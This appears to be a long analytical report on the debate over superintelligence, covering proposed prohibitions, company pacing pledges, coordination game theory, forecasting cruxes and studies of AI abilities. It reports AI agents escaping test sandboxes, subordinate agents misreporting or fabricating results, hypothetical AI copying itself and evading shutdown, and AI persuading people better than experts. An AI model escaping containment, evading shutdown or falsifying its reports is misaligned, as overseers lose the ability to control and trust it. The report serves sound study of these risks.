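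The institute published an American poll at the same time. In it, 64 per cent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent supported robust regulation, and only 5 per cent favoured the present unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95 per cent may include people who want a regulated race or have no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of public opposition, though it comes from an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition.

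The statement sets two conditions but doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met. Scientists who doubt that superintelligence is dangerous could refuse to accept any test of safety, or claim that the required consensus already exists. The statement also includes no means of enforcement, so a government that accepted it would still have to write something like Aguirre's scheme.

### The view that countermeasures suffice

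Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that people can choose well without any prohibition. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune at the start of October 2026 in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He expects machines to become more intelligent in stages, which a French-language article, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, describes as the level of a rat, then a dog, then a person. He thinks this would give engineers time to correct mistakes. He wants systems that pursue specified objectives within built-in guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the remaining risk to that of flying. He would regulate applications but not research, because he fears that alarm about extinction will lead governments to restrict open models and give a few companies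 a monopoly.

The comparison with aircraft only partly supports LeCun. Flying became safe because investigators studied each crash and designers changed the next aircraft. Learning from failures in this way works when most of humanity survives them. It also works because regulators can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, sometimes for more than a year, so the power to stop is one of the countermeasures. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun attributes the escape of AI agents from their tests in 2026 to leaky sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which developers test agents. If he is right, better sandboxes will fix the problem, but the leaks also show that developers relied on a countermeasure that failed.

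LeCun's timetable matters because laws can take years to pass. He says that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size. At a 2026 summit in India, he doubted that superintelligence was near, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). But Digital Watch reports that he is optimistic that other designs could reach the human level within five to ten years. That is not much longer than the three and a half years that, by Aguirre's count, the European Union took to bring its AI Act from proposal into force.

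Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adoption, and argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations, laws and habits also have to change. They think people would keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, over attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

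Executives' reports that AI had not yet affected their firms' productivity or employment support this view. AI companies fit it less well, because they adopt their own systems quickly. If a dangerous system could arise and act inside a laboratory, slow adoption everywhere else would offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system would still have to work through the world's institutions to gain power over the world. That reply is strong against gradual displacement, which requires many organisations to hand over their decisions, but weaker against a system that breaks into computers.

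### What companies and governments have done

In March 2023 Bengio, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman did not sign. Some critics of AI, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, opposed the letter because they thought it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored present misuse.

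Amodei's position has since changed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that he published an essay on 12 September 2026 asking the industry to slow down. He cited early signs of AI improving itself and the July attack on Hugging Face, and said that the models of 2023 had been too weak to act coherently in the world. He hopes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, the risk would be greatly reduced. By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it, but he is not asking anyone to stop training.

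Altman agreed the same day and promised, as Amodei had, to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. These are public promises by competing companies, and each company can withdraw its promise. An evaluator with full access may find a danger and still have no authority to delay a release.

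By then OpenAI had gone further in practice. It paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, and it put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. This is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. It is much weaker evidence that a company could pause for as long as Amodei has in mind, which would be more than twenty times as long. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about a sixth of its lead by pausing for two weeks, while a year's pause would last four times as long as the lead itself.

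Laws can bind a company that changes its mind, but the ones Aguirre reviews do not limit how powerful a system developers may build. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses and regulates others according to risk, and it applies to any company that offers AI in the EU. Aguirre points out that it exempts military systems and governs what companies may deploy in Europe, not what they may develop elsewhere. He also expects weak enforcement against American firms. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. O'Sullivan complains that such rules focus mainly on future systems at the expense of present harms.

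### Whether rivals can stop together

Amodei can slow Anthropic but not China. The difficulty is easier to see in a numerical example in which two rivals, either companies or countries, each decide whether to stop for a year. The figures show how good the result is for one of them.

| | The rival stops | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 0 |
| **Continue** | 4 | 1 |

Each side gets one more point by continuing, whatever its rival does. If both reason this way, both continue and get 1 point each, though each would have got 3 if neither had continued. Promising to stop doesn't change this, because each side still does better by breaking the promise.

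A penalty can remove the incentive to continue secretly. If a party that continues is caught with probability *p* and then loses 2 points, continuing while the rival stops is worth 4 − 2*p* on average. That is less than the 3 points from also stopping once *p* exceeds one half. Aguirre's tamper-resistant chips are in effect a proposal for raising *p*. A government can impose the penalty on companies within its country, but two great powers have no government above them, and the most likely penalty is that the other side resumes as well.

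The 4 in the table is right only if whoever builds superintelligence first gets to use it. Aguirre thinks that such a machine would absorb power instead of granting it to its owner. If he is right and winning alone is worth only 2, a side that expects its rival to stop does best by stopping too. Distrust could still keep both sides building, since stopping alone is worth 0, but each would want an agreement and would mainly need proof that the other was keeping it. This is presumably why he says that the United States and China must first decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. A government that shares LeCun's confidence in guardrails would still value winning alone at 4, so it would have good reason to cheat on an agreement.

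### Cloning and the atomic bomb

Aguirre lists technologies that people have limited, including the bioengineering of humans. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. He adds that armies have not bred cloned soldiers, though it is probably possible. They chose not to without anyone having to stop them. Cloning people offered little profit and no quick military advantage, so a government that banned it gave up very little.

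The atomic bomb is the opposite case. The United States used it in 1945, the Soviet Union tested its own four years later, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Aguirre concedes that efforts to prevent major powers from developing something they strongly want have a poor record. Superintelligence looks more like the bomb than like cloning in this respect, and it has a commercial appeal that the bomb never had.

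Nuclear weapons did not spread to every country that could have built them, however. *On Inevitability* notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted them, and a forecaster at the time might well have called their spread inevitable. Treaties, inspections and the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium helped to limit it. Advanced chips are similarly scarce, and manufacturers can build controls into them, which is impossible with uranium. Trained models are harder to contain, because a thief can copy one in hours.

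Those treaties also left the first nuclear powers with their weapons, and governments agreed to them after the world had seen what the bomb did to two cities. Aguirre expects the will to stop superintelligence to come from either a great deal of campaigning or a serious disaster caused by AI, and he hopes it will be campaigning. A disaster would persuade more people, provided it was small enough that they could still act afterwards.

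## The assumptions on which the positions part

Aguirre and LeCun both want people to stay in charge of intelligent machines, but Aguirre would cap the computing power developers may use, while LeCun would leave research unregulated. They seem to differ less in what they want than in what they expect to happen. To see whether this is true of the wider dispute, we need to separate the kinds of claim each side relies on. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) distinguish five: *facts* about how things are or have been, *forecasts* of how they will be, *causal claims* that one thing brings about or prevents another, *definitions* of what a word covers, and *values*, which are judgements about what is good or bad.

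### The assumptions side by side

The labels below show each assumption's type, not whether it is true. An assumption labeled "fact" is a claim about the present, and it may be wrong.

| Position | Nature of intelligence | Source of goals | Force of competition | Reach of human choice | What is valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can surpass people in every kind of thinking | To think better is to perform better (definition) | None needed | Selection or cooperation among near-human agents can carry them past people (causal claim) | None needed | None needed |
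| Superior machines would take control | Skill in planning and persuasion brings power (causal claim) | Training produces goals that developers did not intend (causal claim) | Firms will deploy unsafe machines because they are useful (forecast) | People will be unable to undo the first serious failure (forecast) | Permanent human disempowerment is a catastrophe (value) |
| Competition would displace people | Machines will do most work better or more cheaply (forecast) | Selection spreads whatever grows fastest, whatever anyone intends (causal claim) | Those who rely on machines outgrow those who do not (causal claim) | Societies will not coordinate in time (forecast) | Control matters even to people who stay rich (value) |
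| Machines ought to succeed humanity | Machines will have more of what makes minds valuable (forecast) | A successor's goals need not be human ones (value) | Free development will produce worthy successors (forecast) | People will be able to recognise a worthy successor (forecast) | People ought to maximise value, whichever species enjoys it (value) |
| Developers can make machines wise | Wisdom is skill with problems that analysis cannot solve (definition) | Training can instil humility and concern for others (causal claim) | Developers will take the time to do it (forecast) | People will be able to correct the machine (forecast) | Good judgement is worth more than obedience to today's values (value) |
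| People can choose which machines to build | Machines can be very useful without being autonomous (forecast) | Developers will be able to build machines with safe goals or none (forecast) | Inspection and penalties can restrain rivals (causal claim) | Advanced AI depends on scarce chips (fact) | The decision belongs to humanity as a whole (value) |

The arguments that machines will replace people rest on different assumptions, so one can fail while another holds. If developers learned to build machines that followed every instruction, the takeover argument would lose its assumption about the machines' goals, but firms would have even more reason to hand decisions to machines. An agreement that removed commercial pressure would weaken the argument from competition, but it would not help a laboratory that had misjudged what its machine would pursue.

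*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion largely by assumptions about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can control it. People who expect AI to advance rapidly and stay under control predict that the first developer will dominate the world. Those who expect it to advance rapidly without control predict human extinction or permanent disempowerment, perhaps as people gradually surrender power to machines. Those who expect slower progress think machines will take over many tasks but leave civilisation recognisable. A government that believes superintelligence is near therefore still has to judge whether anyone could control it before deciding whether to race or to stop.

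### What podcast guests disagree about

In a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak and colleagues analysed nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman often talks to a guest for two or three hours, which gives researchers, executives and investors time to explain their reasons.

Language models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, adding premises that the guest had left unstated. A DeepSeek model and a Claude model each did every step separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final choice. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* used only four kinds of premise. Separating forecasts from present facts mattered because the speakers disagree much more about the future than about the present.

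The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, excluding 40 pairs that came from the same person. In 82 per cent of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent. They then looked for the premises that clashed, and separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a root disagreement.

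The speakers disagree mainly about what causes what and what will happen. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the roots but only 29 per cent of the premises, and forecasts made up 26 and 11 per cent. Facts were less common among the roots (19 per cent) than among the premises (39 per cent), as were values, by a smaller margin (11 and 17 per cent). Koçak and colleagues sum up the underlying issue as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control it, and pessimists as a process whose abilities and failures no one can fully foresee.

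LeCun and Yampolskiy, one of the pairs, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The models listed seven disagreements between them and traced these to three questions: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones, and whether people can count on finding countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. The disagreement about gradual progress also underlies their analogies. LeCun's is the jet engine, which engineers refined over decades, and Yampolskiy's is the perpetual motion machine.

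There may be only two roots rather than three, since two of them set LeCun against the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that an existential failure allows no second chance. The models labelled this premise a fact. It looks more like a definition, because a failure that people could recover from would not be existential. Whether a particular failure would be existential is a forecast. The percentages depend on thousands of such labels.

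The evidence comes from a single podcast, whose guests are not a random sample of experts. Two doctoral students checked the lines of reasoning extracted from 30 summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But models had written the summaries, so the students could not tell what was left out, and they did not check the later step of finding clashes. People's stated reasons may also differ from their actual ones. Values are especially easy to miss because speakers left more than two-fifths of them unstated, and the models had to infer them.

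The method seems able to detect disputes about values, since values accounted for a third of the disagreements over AI companions. But extending the result on existential risk to the argument over succession would be a mistake. LeCun and Yampolskiy can argue about causes and forecasts because they agree that extinction would be terrible, and someone who would welcome conscious successors may not share that view.

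### An organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an *adversarial collaboration* that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In such a project, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They read, debated on a forum, and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, whose view they had to summarise.

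The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate contributed little to this slight convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the growing political response to AI. Misunderstanding does not explain much of the remaining gap either, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

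This definition of catastrophe leaves out any loss of control that most people survive, and the groups were closer on that subject than in their headline figures. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of thinking. The typical sceptic also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but the sceptics' median date for this was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. For a wider set of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the concerned group put the chance over the next thousand years at 40 per cent and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.

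Koçak and colleagues cite the project as independent support for their finding that the sides divide over causes and forecasts. It provides some support, because it used different people and a different method. However, the institute had chosen the participants because their forecasts differed, so they were bound to disagree about forecasts.

Opponents in other fields do not always persuade each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave a complicated answer. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting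 records. This deserves some weight, but most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

### What evidence would change whose mind

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, in per cent, depending on whether an event happens by 2030.

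| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20 | 23.8 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25 | 22.8 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30 | 17.8 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
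| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 2 | 23.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 9 | 21.8 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| The US economy grows by at least 4 per cent a year on average | 25 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Participants spent about ten minutes on most of these estimates, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the "if not" figures from the other answers. The estimates are also from 2023, so they are better evidence of what each group cares about than of what its members think now. They help with three questions that evidence can address.

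*Do current systems have the abilities in question?* If systems that excel at analysis could also handle unfamiliar situations, detect their own likely errors and deal skilfully with people, Kelly would have reason to reconsider his doubt that one machine could beat people at everything. LeCun would have reason to reconsider his view of language models. If systems kept improving at mathematics but stayed poor at the rest, a takeover would look more distant, because it requires strategy and persuasion. But ability alone is weak evidence of danger. The mathematics result would barely change either group's views, and the sceptics responded more to signs that AI could do harm.

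The question most relevant to the takeover argument is whether AI systems overstep their limits and whether correcting them works. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold. The concerned group's estimate would hardly change, partly because its members already thought such a finding fairly likely (25 per cent, against the sceptics' 1 per cent). Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical member of the concerned group.

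The takeover argument would have stronger evidence if systems exceeded their limits without being told to, and then did so more covertly after developers tried to correct them. The view that people can steer AI would gain support if violations became rarer as systems became more capable, and if a correction made in one setting carried over to others. Good behaviour will probably persuade fewer people than bad behaviour, because it may be faked.

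The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Koçak and colleagues compare with Yudkowsky, objects that arguments about existential risk from AI cannot be tested. Yet the concerned group named results that would reassure it. For example, a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would lower its estimate of the risk from about 24 per cent to 2. However, this test is not fully independent, because a panel of the group's choosing would decide whether anyone had found a solution.

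*Can anyone restrain competition?* The best evidence that someone can would be a limit that rivals kept for years to their own disadvantage, with inspections good enough to catch cheating. Even an enforced six-month pause would more than halve the concerned group's estimate, and a longer one would be evidence against the forecast of Hendrycks and of Kulveit and colleagues that competition will defeat coordination. If companies dropped their limits whenever a rival gained ground, Aguirre's plan would look much less feasible, and so would the hope that developers will take the time to make machines wise. Either result would change sceptics' views little. Overall economic growth is a poor test because it does not show whether firms that hand decisions to machines keep outgrowing firms that do not.

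Some events could either raise or lower people's estimates. After longer consideration, the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 17 per cent if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, and at 23 per cent if it did not. This is perhaps because a disaster would frighten governments into acting. In earlier ten-minute answers to a similar question, the deaths had instead raised the estimate, to 37 per cent. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent after such deaths.

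### Disputes that no experiment can settle

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics distrusted them and wanted demonstrations. The most informative question for 2030 was, for the sceptics, whether superforecasters would change their minds and, for the concerned, whether alignment researchers would. Each group was thus looking to people like its own members. By 2030 most of the forecasts will have come true or failed, which will show who predicted the near future better, but how far that skill extends to 2100 will remain uncertain.

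Experiments cannot settle whether people would control superintelligence permanently. No number of safe years could prove that they always will, and if they lost control for good, they could not repeat the experiment.

People who accept the same test results can still disagree about whether machines have surpassed humans, because they define "surpassed" differently. Someone whose definition leaves out activities such as playing with a child, which is Vallor's example, could agree with her about everything machines do and still conclude that they have surpassed people.

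Proof that machines were conscious could not establish that their flourishing would make up for the end of humanity, and no measurement can show whether comfort under benevolent machines is worth the loss of self-government. Koçak and colleagues think disagreements about values call for reframing or negotiation, which would have to happen while people still had the power to refuse.

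## What current systems show of analytic, reflective and social ability

Experiments can settle part of the dispute, and the results so far are mixed. The best systems of 2026 are better than almost anyone at mathematics problems with definite answers, and better than professionals at persuading strangers by text. But they report their own inner states unreliably, and they showed poor judgement when researchers asked them open-ended questions.

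### Mathematics with definite answers

Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which make up Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13 per cent. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38 per cent. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the best score is probably higher now.

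OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. If its models did well only because they had trained on those problems, they should do worse on the 20 that Epoch AI keeps private. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of those 20 and only 25 per cent of the 28, although with so few problems the difference may be chance. Unsolved problems are better protected against such training, since nobody has a solution to leak, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving one of them, the cycle double cover conjecture.

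Probably few mathematicians could solve even a third of Tier 4 unaided, so the best machines seem to outperform nearly everyone on problems of this kind.

### Unfamiliar games

A system might do well at familiar kinds of problem and fail at new ones. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests for this with turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. About 500 members of the public played first, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Models score well if they finish levels in few actions compared with that baseline.

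ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for Astra, from two set-ups that differ in what the model remembers from one move to the next. A language model typically reasons in private before it acts. In the Standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter set-up, its private reasoning also carried over, and software condensed the older parts of a long game instead of losing them. The table shows Astra's scores, in per cent, when ARC Prize allowed different amounts of reasoning before each move.

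| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned. OpenAI had already found that memory matters when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

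The right score to use depends on the comparison. Models should be ranked against one another under the same conditions, which is how ARC Prize defended its official set-up, according to The Decoder. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although Sol had played in the Standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players remembered why they had made their earlier moves. In that set-up, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. People were much cheaper, though. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, enough to pay human testers for about 1,470 attempted games before bonuses.

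Astra's success is good evidence against the idea that machines can only repeat what they have learned. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard success at them as proof of general intelligence. Astra won by turning each game into objects, coordinates and rules, and it invented a shorthand for them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This is analytic thinking applied to new material, but it is little evidence of how Astra would handle situations in which nobody can list the relevant objects or agree on the goal.

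### Telling a report from a guess

Self-reflection is harder to test, because language models have learned from people how to describe an inner life. Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using experiments that Anthropic ran on its Claude models in 2025. The researchers put a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it.

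To find the pattern of activity for a concept such as poetry, the researchers record the model's activity when they ask it to talk about poetry, then subtract its average activity for other words. They add this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detects an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought is about. In control trials, they ask the same question without adding a pattern.

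Lindsey counts an answer as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different answer. A model that says it is a language model may be right only because its training taught it to say so.
- The model does not infer the state from its own earlier words.
- The model represents the state *as* a state of its own, and does not merely feel a pull toward saying "poetry".

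The third condition rules out some apparent successes. Claude Opus 4.1 once denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said it had detected amphitheatres. It could have learned this by reading its own sentence. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. The evidence is that the model has to answer a yes-or-no question about having an unusual thought before it names the thought.

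At the best strength and the best place in the network, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to detect one in 100 control trials. A habit of saying yes could not produce these results, because the model would also say yes when there was nothing to detect. If its true rate of false alarms were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 100 trials would be

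0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the true rate is probably lower than that, and far below 20 per cent. A lucky guess would also have to hit on the right concept. Lindsey checked as well that injecting a concept does not simply make the model more agreeable. The same injections did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions.

Noticing a change is different from identifying it. When the researchers injected random patterns, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 out of 100, but the words it gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", seemed arbitrary. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), therefore grades detection and naming separately. The model is also told in advance that half the trials are controls.

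Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such self-knowledge can go wrong. When the researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, the model described the word as an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it described the word as intended. The model apparently relied on some trace of what it had been about to say. This is a real form of self-monitoring, but anyone able to alter the trace could cause the model to give a false report.

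Opus 4.1 still failed about four times in five under the best conditions. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. The two most capable models did best, so newer ones may do better. Nobody can inject a chosen thought into a person in this way, so there is no human score to compare with its 20 per cent success rate.

### A workspace inside the model

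According to global workspace theory, an influential account of human consciousness, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Claude.

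They began with what the model could talk about. A language model processes text in layers, and the state of its last layer determines the next word. For each earlier layer, they calculated how a small change in its state, *h*, would change the last layer's state, both at that word and at later ones. They then averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(earlier layer).

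Applying J to a state gives a list of words that the state would tend to make the model produce. J is averaged over many contexts because a state might lead to a word in one sentence by coincidence. If the state leads to that word across many contexts, the model is primed to mention the concept, even if it does not do so this time.

The model used the concepts they found in this way to reason as well as to prepare what it would say. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was reading a Spanish passage. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. It gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the old currency, but it went on writing in Spanish.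 The model's reports and reasoning thus depended on the same internal state, while its routine language did not. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, Claude still conversed normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", in Anthropic's summary.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory in neuroscience, accept that the model can make information available for flexible use. They think consciousness also requires self-monitoring, and they see only "preliminary signatures" of that. One is that when Claude read fabricated search results, its workspace contained words such as "fake" and "fraud" that its answer did not necessarily express. They also note that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the answer. People also invent explanations of their own behaviour.

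Anthropic studied its own models, and the commentators have an interest in a finding that extends their theory. However, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the results on another model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. They add to Lindsey's results by providing evidence that the contents a model can report are the ones it reasons with, so its self-reflection could be useful to it.

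### Whether models know when they are wrong

A system that could recognise its likely errors could check its work or ask for help when it needed to. This takes two skills. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. It *discriminates* well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A system that is right nine times in ten and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong.

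Lindsey cites earlier studies in which models could to some extent estimate what they know, and adds that they also sometimes claim knowledge they lack or deny knowledge they have. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures seems to be improving slowly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that the leading models they tested on standard benchmarks have become more accurate but are still poor at making this distinction.

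A system can partly compensate by having one model check another. In the research runs that Kirgis and colleagues describe, subordinate agents misreported or made up results five times, and the lead agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case. Checking works for factual errors that a second look can expose, but in the same runs it worked much less well for errors of judgement.

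### Tests of social understanding

Language models do very well on written tests of social ability. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, reported that some could outdo people at choosing how to behave in social situations. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people, though Schlegel and colleagues took the human figure from the earlier studies that validated the tests. They also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test, gave those questions to people, and judged the model proficient at writing them.

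The tests cover what psychologists call ability emotional intelligence, which *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* describes as understanding the causes, expression and regulation of emotions. The models evidently have a great deal of this knowledge, but their scores may not mean what the same scores would mean for a person.

Psychologists use test scores as signs of something broader. A person's vocabulary, for example, is a fairly good guide to their general intelligence, because people pick up words by understanding what they read and hear. The same inference fails for a dictionary, which contains every word in the test but has no intelligence. Someone who can explain in writing why a colleague is upset can usually also notice it at work, so the written test predicts how the person will behave. A machine that learned from text may be able to give the written explanation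 without being able to notice the problem in practice. The test question also states that there is an emotional problem and picks out the relevant facts, while much of social skill in real life lies in noticing these things unprompted.

Tests of theory of mind face the same difficulty. In the best-known kind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket must understand that Sally can believe something false. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of versions of the story and learned that the first container is the right answer. Researchers can check for this by changing a detail that reverses the answer, such as having Sally watch through a window as Anne moves the marble. A model that tracks what Sally knows would answer "the box", while one that had learned the usual pattern would still answer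 "the basket". Correct answers to unfamiliar variations are therefore better evidence of theory of mind than a high score on the original test.

### Persuasion

A conversation's effect on a real person is harder to fake. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

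| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

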